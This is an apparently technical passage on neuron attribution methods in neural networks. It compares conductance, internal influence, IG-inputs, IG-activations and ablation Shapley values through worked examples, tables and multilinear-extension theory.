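"How Important Is a Neuron?" offers no uniqueness theorem for conductance, but argues that it is the mathematically natural refinement of integrated gradients. This case is weaker than the one for integrated gradients itself, because other rules also split a layer's total completely.

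### The curve that a layer traces

The definition needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to their software to compute it, and the program scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the problem with a short piece of algebra. They moved the sum over inputs inside the integral:

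$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\left[\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\right]d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ increases, input $i$ moves at the constant rate $x_i-x'_i$. By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which unit $j$ moves in response, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

This is the general path formula applied to $G$ instead of $F$, along the curve that the layer's activations trace while the input moves in a straight line. In the small network, that curve is $b=a^2$. As in Lerma and Lucas's picture for a product of two inputs, the credit for $a$ is the area under the curve in the unit square, $\tfrac13$, and the credit for $b$ is the remaining $\tfrac23$. Unit $b$ gets more credit because it grows mostly when $a$ is already large.

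The new form leads to a simple algorithm:

1. Place $n$ equal steps between the baseline input and the actual input, giving points $x^{(0)},x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$.
2. At each point, run the network forward to record the activations and backward to obtain the gradients. The starting point needs only a forward pass.
3. For each unit, multiply the gradient at each point by the change in activation since the previous point, and add up the products:

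$$\mathrm{Cond}_j\approx\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y_j}\left[y_j(x^{(k)})-y_j(x^{(k-1)})\right].$$

The running time is proportional to the number of steps, as with ordinary integrated gradients, and the same $n$ passes can score every unit in the network.

With five steps, this sum gives 0.44 to $a$ and 0.76 to $b$, a total that is 20% too high. With 100 steps it gives 0.338 and 0.672. Most of the error comes from using the gradient at the end of each step. Averaging the gradients at the start and end of each step gives 0.34 and 0.66 with five steps, and the total is exactly 1 because the output is a product of two units. The completeness check on the number of steps also works here.

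Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the hidden curve may double back even though every input moves in one direction. This has an awkward consequence. Change the second unit to $b=4x(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and keep $a=x$ and $F=ab$. The output is 0 at both ends. The conductance of $b$ is

$$\int_0^1 x(4-8x)\,dx=-\tfrac23,$$

and that of $a$ is $+\tfrac23$. The credits sum correctly to zero. But $b$ has the same activation on the actual input as on the baseline, so ablating it to that baseline value changes nothing. Its credit reflects only what happened on the way. The axiom of non-decreasing positivity rules out such paths for inputs, and nothing rules them out for hidden layers.

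Lundstrom and colleagues also extended conductance to part of an input. If an attribution map highlights a face in a photograph, summing $C_{ij}$ over only the pixels in that patch gives each hidden unit's share of the highlight. In the two-input grid, the patch containing only $x_1$ gives $\tfrac13$ through each unit. To avoid computing every derivative, they slightly change just the patch's pixels at each point on the line, measure how much each hidden unit changes, and multiply that change by the unit's gradient. They choose the number of steps so that the credit for the patch and the credit for the rest of the image add up to the unit's conductance.

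### Averaging the gradient without the movement

Conductance pairs each gradient with the unit's movement at the same moment. Leaving out the movement gives an average gradient. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed such a measure independently at about the same time. Their internal influence is

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j=\int \left.\frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\right|_{H(x)}P(x)\,dx,$$

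where $P$ is any probability distribution over inputs. If $P$ is concentrated on one image, the result is the plain gradient at that image. If $P$ covers all pictures of cats, it is the unit's typical influence on that class. If $P$ is uniform on the line from baseline to input, the measure becomes $\int_0^1 \partial G/\partial y_j\,d\alpha$, which gives $\tfrac13$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12$ for $b$ in the small network.

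Internal influence has its own uniqueness theorem, which doesn't use completeness. For inputs, the theorem rests on three axioms. First, in a linear model, each input's influence equals its coefficient. Second, if two functions have the same slope for an input wherever $P$ has weight, that input has the same influence in both. Third, the influence under a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the influences under each distribution. The proof starts with a distribution concentrated on a single point, where a linear function with the same slope can replace the original, so the influence must equal that slope. Mixing points then gives the average slope over $P$. Two more axioms extend the result to hidden units. A unit's influence must not depend on how the analyst cuts the network, provided the unit's own computation and its effect on the output stay the same. A hidden unit that perfectly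 predicts an input must have the same influence as that input.

Dhamdhere and colleagues objected that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If $y=-x$ and the output is $y$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to $-1$. The internal influence of $y$ is $+1$, whereas its conductance is $-1$. Leino and colleagues replied that influence and attribution are different quantities, and that they saw no reason why influences should sum to anything. They added that some established measures of voting power in game theory do not satisfy completeness either. Internal influence correctly describes how the output would change if the unit rose, while conductance describes how the unit's actual fall changed the output, so only conductance can serve as a share of the total change.

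Multiplying the average gradient by the unit's total change in activation repairs the sign. It gives the rule known as IG-inputs:

$$\mathrm{IGinp}_j=(y_j-y'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\,d\alpha,$$

where $y'_j$ is the unit's activation on the baseline input and the gradients again come from interpolated inputs. Hanna and colleagues introduced the rule for connections in language models, and others have since applied it to units. Because text has no halfway points, their path mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts.

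Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that IG-inputs misspecifies the path integral. Moving the input in equal steps doesn't move a hidden unit in equal steps, so each gradient should count in proportion to how far the unit moves at that point. IG-inputs instead averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the unit's total movement. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but consider IG-inputs a reasonable approximation when a unit's steps are roughly equal. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise describes both rules as weighted sums of gradients, with equal weights in IG-inputs and weights that vary by step in conductance.

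The size of the error has an exact expression. The average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j-\mathrm{IGinp}_j=\mathrm{Cov}_\alpha\!\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j},\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\right),$$

with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1. In the small network, unit $a$ moves at a constant rate, so its covariance is zero and both rules give $\tfrac13$. Unit $b$ moves at rate $2\alpha$ and its gradient is $\alpha$. Their covariance is $2\cdot\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac16$, which is the gap between its conductance of $\tfrac23$ and its IG-inputs credit of $\tfrac12$. The IG-inputs credits sum to $\tfrac56$ instead of 1 for the same reason. IG-inputs underpays units that move fastest where the output is most sensitive to them.

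The error vanishes when the steps are equal or when the gradient is constant. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) shows that if the later layers' gradients are constant along the path, the integral for a hidden unit reduces to its activation times its gradient. If the earlier layers' gradients are also constant, the credit for each input reduces to the input times its gradient. The covariance can also be small because a unit's speed and its gradient vary independently.

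*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) repeats that the IG-inputs formula is technically incorrect, but reports that it agrees strongly with conductance on a benchmark of language-model circuits. The paper suggests that activations move in fairly even steps in these models. Even steps would explain the agreement, but so would steady gradients, or step sizes and gradients whose fluctuations are unrelated. The result supports using IG-inputs as a substitute for conductance on similar tasks, but doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

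### Treating activations as inputs

The other route into the layer ignores how the input produced the activations. IG-activations moves the activations themselves in a straight line from their baseline values $y'$ to their actual values $y$:

$$\mathrm{IGact}_j=(y_j-y'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\bigl(y'+\beta(y-y')\bigr)\,d\beta.$$

This is the ordinary integrated-gradients formula with $G$ as the network and the layer as its input, so all the axioms carry over and the credits sum to $G(y)-G(y')$. In the small network, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\beta$ at each point, so each unit gets $\int_0^1\beta\,d\beta=\tfrac12$.

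Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed the method for learned features in language models. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activation vector as a sum of many candidate patterns, only a few of them active at once. In one example, they compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measure how much more likely the model makes "are" than "is". They interpolate each feature between its values on the two prompts at ten points. The resulting scores estimate the effect of patching a feature, so their sign is the opposite of a credit's. When there is no second prompt, they use zero as the baseline.

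Conductance doesn't allow that last choice, because its baseline for a hidden unit is whatever activation the baseline input produces, which need not be zero or the unit's mean over a dataset. An analyst who wants credits relative to one of those values has to interpolate the activations, but the network may never produce the intermediate states. Halfway along the straight line, for example, the activations are $a=b=\tfrac12$, which the small network can't produce because it always computes $b=a^2$. Conductance uses only activations that some interpolated input produces, but those inputs may themselves be unnatural, such as a half-darkened photograph or a mixture of two words' embeddings.

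IG-activations also takes more computation in a deep network. Marks and colleagues explain that units can share a pass only if none of them lies downstream of another. Suppose unit $c$ copies unit $a$ and the output equals $c$. If a program sets both to interpolated values, changes in $a$ no longer reach $c$, so $c$ gets all the credit and $a$ gets none. The program must therefore work through the layers separately, and the number of passes grows with the number of steps multiplied by the network's depth. In a six-layer transformer with three successive groups of units per layer, ten steps take 180 forward and backward passes. Conductance and IG-inputs need about ten passes for the whole network.

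The direct and indirect routes agree whenever the layer's curve is a straight line that never doubles back. A first layer that is linear in the input always produces such a line. Units that move unevenly but in proportion to each other can too. If both units were $x^2$, with $F=ab$ as before, each would get a credit of $\tfrac12$ under both conductance and IG-activations. IG-inputs would give each only $\tfrac13$, because it also depends on how fast the units move along the line.

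### Which total the credit divides

The table collects the credits for the original small network, where $a=x$, $b=x^2$ and $F=ab$. All baseline values are zero.

| Method | Credit for $a$ | Credit for $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-activations, both units moved together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Internal influence along the line | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
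| Gradient at the actual input × change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-activations, one unit moved alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Single ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Internal influence matches IG-inputs only because both units change by 1. The gradient matches single ablation because the output is linear in each unit when the other is held fixed.

Conductance and IG-activations share the same total, but the players are the inputs in conductance and the hidden units in IG-activations on a whole layer. For conductance, the inputs grow in proportion and each receives its Aumann–Shapley credit. Conductance then measures how much of that credit passes through each hidden unit. For IG-activations, the units themselves grow in proportion, and each receives its Aumann–Shapley value for $G$.

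We can see the difference by changing only the first part of the network, so that $b=x^9$ instead of $x^2$. Both units still go from 0 to 1, and the output is still their product, so no experiment that intervenes on the layer alone could detect the change. IG-activations still gives each unit half the credit, but the conductances become $\tfrac1{10}$ and $\tfrac9{10}$ because $b$ now grows almost entirely near the end of the path.

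This dependence on earlier layers is appropriate for studying how the output developed as the input moved away from its baseline, but it is a drawback for measuring what each unit contributes to the finished computation. An ablation experiment sets units to their values at the two ends of the path and does not use the curve between them. IG-activations is therefore closer in form to an ablation, although it also uses fractional values between the endpoints.

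### Moving one unit alone

IG-activations gives a very different result if the analyst interpolates a single unit and leaves the others in its layer at their actual values. Let $y_{-j}$ stand for those other activations. The credit is then

$$(y_j-y'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\bigl(y_{-j},\,y'_j+\beta(y_j-y'_j)\bigr)d\beta
=G(y_{-j},y_j)-G(y_{-j},y'_j).$$

The equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the slope of a function of one variable gives its total change. The right-hand side is the output with everything intact minus the output with unit $j$ ablated, which is the single-ablation effect. One forward pass with the unit ablated gives the same number without integration.

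The integral corrects for saturation in the unit's own effect, but not for a backup unit that can produce the same output. Suppose the output is $\min(a+b,1)$ and both units equal 1. Moving either unit from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1 leaves the output at 1, so each gets 0, as in the OR case with single ablations. Moving them together gives each a credit of $\tfrac12$, because the output rises until both reach $\tfrac12$ and then stays flat.

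Published formulas don't always make clear which version they describe. Arora and colleagues, in their paper on the neuron basis, define IG-activations with one unit set to its interpolated value. Marks and colleagues likewise present their formula as an approximation to patching one unit, but they also let units that don't depend on one another share a computation. Hanna and colleagues describe making one set of passes for each group of units computed in parallel, which means all the units in a group move together.

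Units in the same layer don't feed into one another, but later layers can still combine them, as the product $ab$ does. Interpolating them together therefore estimates a different quantity from patching one unit at a time. For the small network, the joint calculation converges to $\tfrac12$ per unit as the number of steps grows, whereas patching one unit has an effect of 1. When a unit is itself a vector, such as the output of an attention head, interpolating that whole vector alone gives component attributions that sum to the head's exact ablation effect, and each component's share is its Aumann–Shapley value within the head.

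## Theory: when the path integral equals the ablation Shapley value

When $F=ab$ and both units rise from 0 to 1, IG-activations gives each unit a credit of ½. The Shapley value of the ablation game is also ½ for each unit, although it uses no fractional activations. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) connects the two by extending a game from on/off settings to fractional ones. This lets the Shapley value be written as an integral of gradients too, and comparing its integrand with that of IG-activations shows when the two credits must agree.

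### The multilinear extension

Let $z_j$ be a setting between 0 and 1 for unit $j$. The multilinear extension of an ablation game $v$ is

$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{j\in S}z_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-z_j).$$

When every $z_j$ is 0 or 1, only one term remains and $\hat v$ equals $v$. $\hat v$ is linear in each $z_j$ separately, and it is the only such function that matches $v$ at these corners. The AND game extends to $ab$ and the OR game to $a+b-ab$.

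*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives the formula a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose each unit $j$ stays intact with probability $z_j$, independently of the others. The two products then give the probability that exactly the units in $S$ stay intact, so $\hat v(z)$ is the average output over these random ablations.

Because $\hat v$ is linear in $z_i$, its slope in that direction is its value at $z_i=1$ minus its value at $z_i=0$. On the diagonal, where every setting equals $t$, this slope is the average effect of restoring unit $i$ when each other unit is intact with probability $t$. Write $s$ for the number of units in $S$, and $\delta_i(S)$ for the change in output when unit $i$ joins them. Then

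$$\partial_i\hat v(t,\dots,t)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\delta_i(S)\,t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}.$$

Integrating the powers of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^1t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}\,dt=\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

which is the weight of $S$ in the Shapley value. Therefore

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\partial_i\hat v(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

This is the same random-arrival argument that underlies the diagonal formula, but here it is exact for any number of players. The slope for $a$ is $t$ in the AND game and $1-t$ in the OR game, and both integrate to ½.

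Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, turned the integral into an estimator. Their program draws a random set of intact features for each of a series of probabilities and measures the effect of adding each feature to that set. On small neural networks, its estimates varied less than those from sampling random feature orders. Pairing every random set with its complement reduced the variance further.

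### Conditions for agreement

IG-activations follows the same diagonal with a different function. Rescale a layer's units so that 0 is each unit's baseline activation and 1 its actual activation, and let $g(z)$ be the network's output at the setting $z$. An ablation puts every unit at 0 or 1, so $g$ and $\hat v$ agree at the corners. The IG-activations credit is the integral of $\partial_i g$ along the diagonal, which makes the gap between the two credits

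$$\mathrm{IGact}_i-\phi_i=\int_0^1\partial_i(g-\hat v)(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

Computing $g(t,\dots,t)$ takes one run of the network, with every unit moved a fraction $t$ of the way from its baseline to its actual activation. Computing $\hat v(t,\dots,t)$ means averaging the output over runs in which each unit is independently set to its actual activation with probability $t$ and to its baseline otherwise. Each unit has the same average activation under both procedures. If the output is linear in each unit separately, the average output is also the same, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Then $g=\hat v$, and the credits are equal.

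The strength of the interactions doesn't affect whether the two methods agree. In $1000abc$, ablating any one unit removes the entire output, and both methods give each unit a third of it. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves the result for a product of any number of inputs and any baseline.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives an example in which the path integral and the Shapley value agree when the baseline is not zero. A firm's spending on an imported good is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86.

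| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gradient × change | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |
| Shapley value | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

The methods also agree when the output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single unit, even if those functions are nonlinear. Each unit's contribution then does not depend on the other units, so the unit gets the same credit along every path and in every order. Because both methods are additive, they still agree when such a sum is added to a multilinear function.

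For functions in this combined class, the dispute over axioms largely disappears. Sun and Sundararajan prove that only one method satisfies dummy, additivity, equal treatment of all variables, affine scale invariance and a sign condition. Under the sign condition, if the function never falls as a variable rises, that variable never receives negative credit for being raised. They also prove that the two values coincide only for functions in this class.

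The converse assumes that the two methods agree for every baseline and actual value. At a single pair, they can agree for other functions too. If $F=a^2b^2$ and both units go from 0 to 1, both methods give each unit ½ by symmetry. If $a$ goes from 1 to 2 instead, integrated gradients gives about 1.17 to $a$ and 2.83 to $b$, whereas the Shapley value gives 1.5 and 2.5. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, generalise the symmetric case. After rescaling, the credits match for any product that applies the same function to every unit, such as $e^ae^b$, and for any sum of such products. As Hama and colleagues acknowledge, these functions are still quite special, because swapping two units within a product must leave it unchanged.

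### Curvature combined with interaction

The path integral and the ablation Shapley value can therefore differ only if at least one unit affects the output nonlinearly and also interacts with another unit. Polynomials show how these two conditions combine. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), if a gradient-based method meets a continuity condition, the way it divides credit for individual monomials determines how it divides credit for any smooth function with a power series.

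Suppose such a product contains $k$ units, unit $i$ has the exponent $m_i$, and all units go from 0 to 1. Ablating any unit makes the product zero, so the Shapley value splits the credit into $k$ equal parts. Integrated gradients gives unit $i$ the share

$$\int_0^1m_i\,t^{m_1+\dots+m_k-1}\,dt=\frac{m_i}{m_1+\dots+m_k}.$$

For $a^3$, both methods assign all the credit to $a$, and for $abc$ they assign a third to each unit. Their results differ for $ab^2$, where the exponents are unequal.

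When a function is a sum of terms, the two methods can disagree only on terms that mix units. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) separates each variable's credit into what it achieves alone and what the other variables add to it. For $a+ab^2$, both methods give $a$ full credit for the first term, but the path integral adds a third of $ab^2$ while the ablation Shapley value adds half.

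The starting point matters less than the size of the changes. Feng and colleagues work out both credits for $ab^2$ with arbitrary baselines. If $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes from baseline, subtracting their formulas gives a gap of

$$\frac{\Delta a\,(\Delta b)^2}{6},$$

by which the Shapley credit for $a$ exceeds the integrated-gradients credit. Halving both changes cuts the gap to an eighth.

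For any smooth function, the methods agree on the second-order approximation, which contains only constants, single units, squares of single units and products of two units. Any gap comes from third-order and higher terms. A contrasting prompt that leaves most activations nearly unchanged should therefore bring the two values closer together than zero ablation would, provided that no unit crosses a sharp bend in the function between the two sets of activations.

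### Four worked divergences

In each example below, both units go from 0 to 1.

| Output | Ablation game | IG-activations for $a$, $b$ | Shapley value for $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab^2$ | AND | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-2)$ | AND | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $\min(1,2a+b)$ | OR | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $a(1-a)b$ | Always 0 | −1/6, 1/6 | 0, 0 |

For $ab^2$, the gradients at the point $a=b=t$ on the diagonal are $t^2$ for $a$ and $2t^2$ for $b$, so the path integral gives $b$ twice the credit. The exponent doesn't affect the ablation Shapley values, since $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$.

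The second function describes a neuron with a threshold. Neither unit alone can raise $2a+b$ above 2, so the ablation game is AND. Along the diagonal, the output is zero until $t=\tfrac23$. Over the remaining third of the path, its slopes are 2 in $a$ and 1 in $b$, which gives credits of ⅔ and ⅓. The saturating function has the same slopes until $t=\tfrac13$ and is flat afterwards, so the path credits are the same. Either unit alone saturates it, so its ablation game is OR.

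Larger weights widen the gap. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(1000a+b-1000)$, IG-activations gives $b$ only 1/1001 of the credit. But ablating either unit removes the whole output, so the Shapley value still gives each unit half.

In the last example, the output is zero at every corner but not between them. On the diagonal it equals $t^2(1-t)$, which rises to 4/27 at $t=\tfrac23$ and falls back to zero. The gradient for $a$ is $(1-2t)t$, which integrates to $\tfrac12-\tfrac23=-\tfrac16$. The gradient for $b$ is $t(1-t)$, which integrates to $\tfrac16$. These credits reflect the output between the corners, which no combination of full ablations would reveal. Multiplying the output by 1,000 multiplies the credits by 1,000 but leaves every ablation at zero, so ablation results alone cannot bound the gap between these credits and the ablation Shapley values.

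Ordinary ReLU networks can produce the same effect. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-|2a-1|)$, which two small layers can compute, is also zero at all four corners. IG-activations gives $-\tfrac23$ to $a$ and $+\tfrac23$ to $b$.

Plain ReLU networks are poor candidates for exact agreement. Away from its kinks, such a network is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its units don't interact there. Any interaction comes from the kinks, which are also the source of the curvature. But a multilinear function with no interaction in some small region has none anywhere, because a polynomial's values in that region determine it everywhere. A ReLU network therefore belongs to Sun and Sundararajan's class only if its units never interact.

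Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 noisy samples from an additive function of five variables and compared the path-integral and Shapley credits at 100 points. The two credits are equal for the true function, and the networks showed only small gaps between them. The gaps were larger for a second function of eight variables, which included a product, a term of the form $ab^2$, a maximum and an absolute value, but they were not substantially larger for the fitted networks than for the true function. Feng and colleagues concluded that the differences were not excessively big. This is mild reassurance, because they tested the inputs of regression networks with at most eight variables, and hidden units in large models may interact in much less orderly ways.

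### Splitting a unit into many parts

The Aumann–Shapley value is a limit of Shapley values, so there must be a way to get from one column of the table to the other. In $ab^2$, replace $b$ with $n$ equal parts that analysts can ablate separately. If $k$ parts are intact, $b=k/n$ and restoring $a$ raises the output by $(k/n)^2$. In a random order, $a$ is equally likely to return after $0,1,\dots,n$ of the parts, so its Shapley value is

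$$\frac1{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^n\frac{k^2}{n^2}=\frac{2n+1}{6n}.$$

This is ½ with one part, about 0.417 with two, and 0.35 with ten. As the number of parts grows, it approaches ⅓, the integrated-gradients credit.

The multilinear extension shows that the excess comes from variance. At the point $t$, each part of $b$ is intact with probability $t$, so the average of $b^2$ is the square of the average plus the variance, or $t^2+t(1-t)/n$. Integrating gives $\tfrac13+\tfrac1{6n}$, as before. The straight path leaves out the variance term, which shrinks as $b$ is split into more parts.

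Only $b$ needs to be split, because the output is nonlinear in $b$ but linear in $a$. If $a$ is split instead, variation in the number of intact parts averages out, and $b$ still gets half the credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the general limit geometrically. In the ordinary Shapley value, each ordering of the features defines a path along the edges of a cube from baseline to input. Dividing every feature into many small steps turns the cube into a fine grid, and random walks through the grid concentrate around the diagonal. If the function is smooth, the average over these walks approaches integrated gradients. *OperatorSHAP* illustrates the convergence on a model of the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid flow. Shapley values for 128 grid points, rescaled for the number of points, followed the predicted Aumann–Shapley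 curve more closely than those for 32 points.

The splitting example also shows a practical weakness of the Shapley value. The credit for $a$ falls from ½ to 5/12 when an analyst describes $b$ as two half-size neurons, although the network has not changed. IG-activations assigns $a$ a credit of ⅓ in both descriptions. Shapley credits for whole attention heads therefore cannot be compared directly with the summed credits for the heads' individual dimensions.

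In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to approximate the Shapley value by modifying integrated gradients. Their method starts integrated gradients from randomly chosen coalitions, in which some features already have their final values, and averages the results. They report that the scores closely resemble Shapley values in a simulated maze. But their proof shows only that the two methods' scores have the same total, which completeness already guarantees. For $ab^2$, their sampling rule would give $a$ a score of 5/12, halfway between the 1/3 from integrated gradients and the Shapley value of 1/2. For $\min(1,2a+b)$, it would leave the ratio of the scores at 2 to 1, as in integrated gradients, because the output is saturated once either feature is present.

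### Credit for units in several layers

So far, all the units have been in one layer. Circuits usually contain units that feed into one another, and for such units the choice of method matters even when everything is linear.

Suppose unit $u$ copies the input, unit $w$ copies $u$, and the output equals $w$. As the input rises from 0 to 1, all of the change passes through $u$ and then through $w$, so each unit has a conductance of 1 and the conductances sum to twice the output. In the ablation game, the output is 1 only if both units are intact, so each has a Shapley value of a half. In a chain of ten such units, each would have a conductance of 1 and a Shapley value of a tenth.

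When two hidden units lie in series, conductance credits each with the full contribution that passes through them, while the Shapley value divides that contribution between them. The Shapley value is the natural choice for stating what fraction of the output each unit accounts for, but it makes each unit in a long chain look less important than an equally indispensable unit in a short one.

A path method can also divide the credit once if it interpolates gates on the units instead of their activations. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al.) uses such gates. A gate $\alpha$ sets a unit to $\alpha$ times the value it computes from its current inputs plus $1-\alpha$ times its value on the contrasting run. Later units then compute their values from the gated ones. When every gate is 0 or 1, this is activation patching, and the outputs form the ablation game. With a zero baseline, the two-unit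 chain outputs $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the gates of the first and second units. Integrating the gradient as both gates rise together from 0 to 1 gives each unit ½, which is its Shapley value.

The method in *Matryoshka Attribution* trains a score for each gate, starting with all scores equal. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of plain gradient training gives, on average, integrated gradients over the gates, minus the mean score.

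The same principle holds with residual connections, though the shares differ. Let $w$ copy $u$ as before, and let the output be $u+w$, as when two components write to the residual stream and the second reads the first's output. The output changes by 2, and the conductances are 2 for $u$ and 1 for $w$. With gates, the output is $\alpha+\alpha\beta$, and the path credits are 1.5 and 0.5, which are also the Shapley values.

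A backup unit can receive credit even when it is inactive. Suppose $u=1$, and $w$ supplies whatever $u$ leaves missing, so that $w=1-u$ and the output is $u+w$. In the intact network $w$ is zero, the same as its baseline. Overwriting the activations directly gives $w$ no credit, because it stays at zero. But the gated output is $\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta$, the OR function, so both the gated path and the Shapley value give $w$ half the credit. This is misleading as an account of how the network produced this output, though it is sensible if the aim is to list the parts that could sustain a behaviour.

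The condition on curvature still applies with gates. If the second unit squares the first, the gated output is $\alpha^2\beta$. The path integral then gives ⅔ of the credit to the first unit and ⅓ to the second, while the Shapley values are still ½ each. The same mismatch occurs when both factors of a later product depend on the same earlier unit, because each factor then contains that unit's gate.

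### Linear and curved parts of a transformer

Transformers contain more products of activations than plain ReLU networks, so the two methods have more opportunities to agree. An attention head computes weights that determine how much each word position draws from each other position, then uses them to take a weighted sum of value vectors. If the analyst holds the weights fixed, the head's output is linear in the value vectors. If the weights can vary, the output is a product of weights and values, and is linear in each when they count as separate units. The raw attention scores are also products of queries and keys.

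Many recent language models also use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of them a gate. The product is multilinear in these two numbers, so each gets credit for half of it if both start from zero. The product may not be multilinear in earlier units, because both numbers come from the same residual stream, and one earlier unit can influence both and appear squared.

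Activation functions such as ReLU are nonlinear in the sum they receive. A gate therefore enters the product linearly if the unit is defined as its value after the activation function, but not if it is defined as the value before. The softmax that converts attention scores into weights is also nonlinear, because it exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. The exponential alone produces a modest gap between the two methods. For $e^{2a+b}$, the integrated-gradients share for $a$ is 67% and the Shapley share is 62%.

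Normalisation can cause much more trouble. It rescales a vector of activations to a standard size, so doubling the whole vector changes almost nothing. For a vector with two units, a common version computes

$$F=\frac{a}{\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2+\varepsilon}},$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Let $a$ and $b$ both go from 0 to 1, with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The Shapley values are about 1.21 and −0.21. The IG-activations credits are about 4.30 and −3.30, and they grow without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Near the zero baseline, tiny differences between the two units would change the direction of the vector and hence the output, so the gradients there are enormous. Their sum is still correct, because the large positive and negative credits cancel.

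Starting both units at ½ instead of 0 solves most of the problem. The IG-activations credits are then about 0.35 and −0.35, and the Shapley values are about 0.32 and −0.32. This is a good reason to avoid interpolating an entire residual-stream vector from zero.

Analysts can also remove two sources of curvature by freezing the normalisation divisor and the attention pattern. The agreement between the path integral and the ablation Shapley value then applies to the partly frozen network. In a real ablation the divisor and the pattern change, so the Shapley value may be different.

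### Choosing between the values

Sundararajan and Najmi show which axioms distinguish integrated gradients from the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Both methods satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Under some technical conditions in each case, integrated gradients is the only method that also satisfies proportionality, and the Shapley value is the only one that also satisfies demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity requires that if a function never falls as an input rises, raising that input must not reduce its credit.

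Integrated gradients can break this rule when a unit saturates. Let $F=\min(a,1)\,b$ with $b=1$ and a zero baseline. At $a=1$, each unit gets ½. Raising $a$ to 2 leaves the output at 1, but the credit for $a$ drops to ¼ and the credit for $b$ rises to ¾. This happens because $a$ now saturates halfway along the path, when $b$ is only ½, and $b$ gets the credit for all the growth after that. It would be odd to treat a neuron as less important because it fired more strongly. The Shapley value is ½ for each unit in both cases.

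Proportional credit is appealing when units are summed inside a larger computation. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. They find the first result "a bit more principled". For their other example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the same point, the preprint mistakenly lists Shapley credits of 2.5 and −1.5. Its own definition gives a half to each, so the example does not support its interpretation that $x_2$ pulls the minimum down.

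They also repeat the objection that the Shapley value relies on unrealistic mixtures of input and baseline. This argument is weaker for hidden units, because a layer at half its usual activation may be just as unrealistic as one with half its units ablated. The normalisation example also shows that proportional scaling can pass through a very unstable region.

The intended use is a better guide. Someone deciding which heads to remove will switch off combinations of them completely, and the Shapley value averages the effects of those interventions. The Shapley value also works when the output is a yes-or-no measure such as accuracy on one example. *OperatorSHAP* points out that integrated gradients gives zero credit to everything when the output is piecewise constant, because the gradient is zero wherever it exists. Feng and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it also applies to models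 built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

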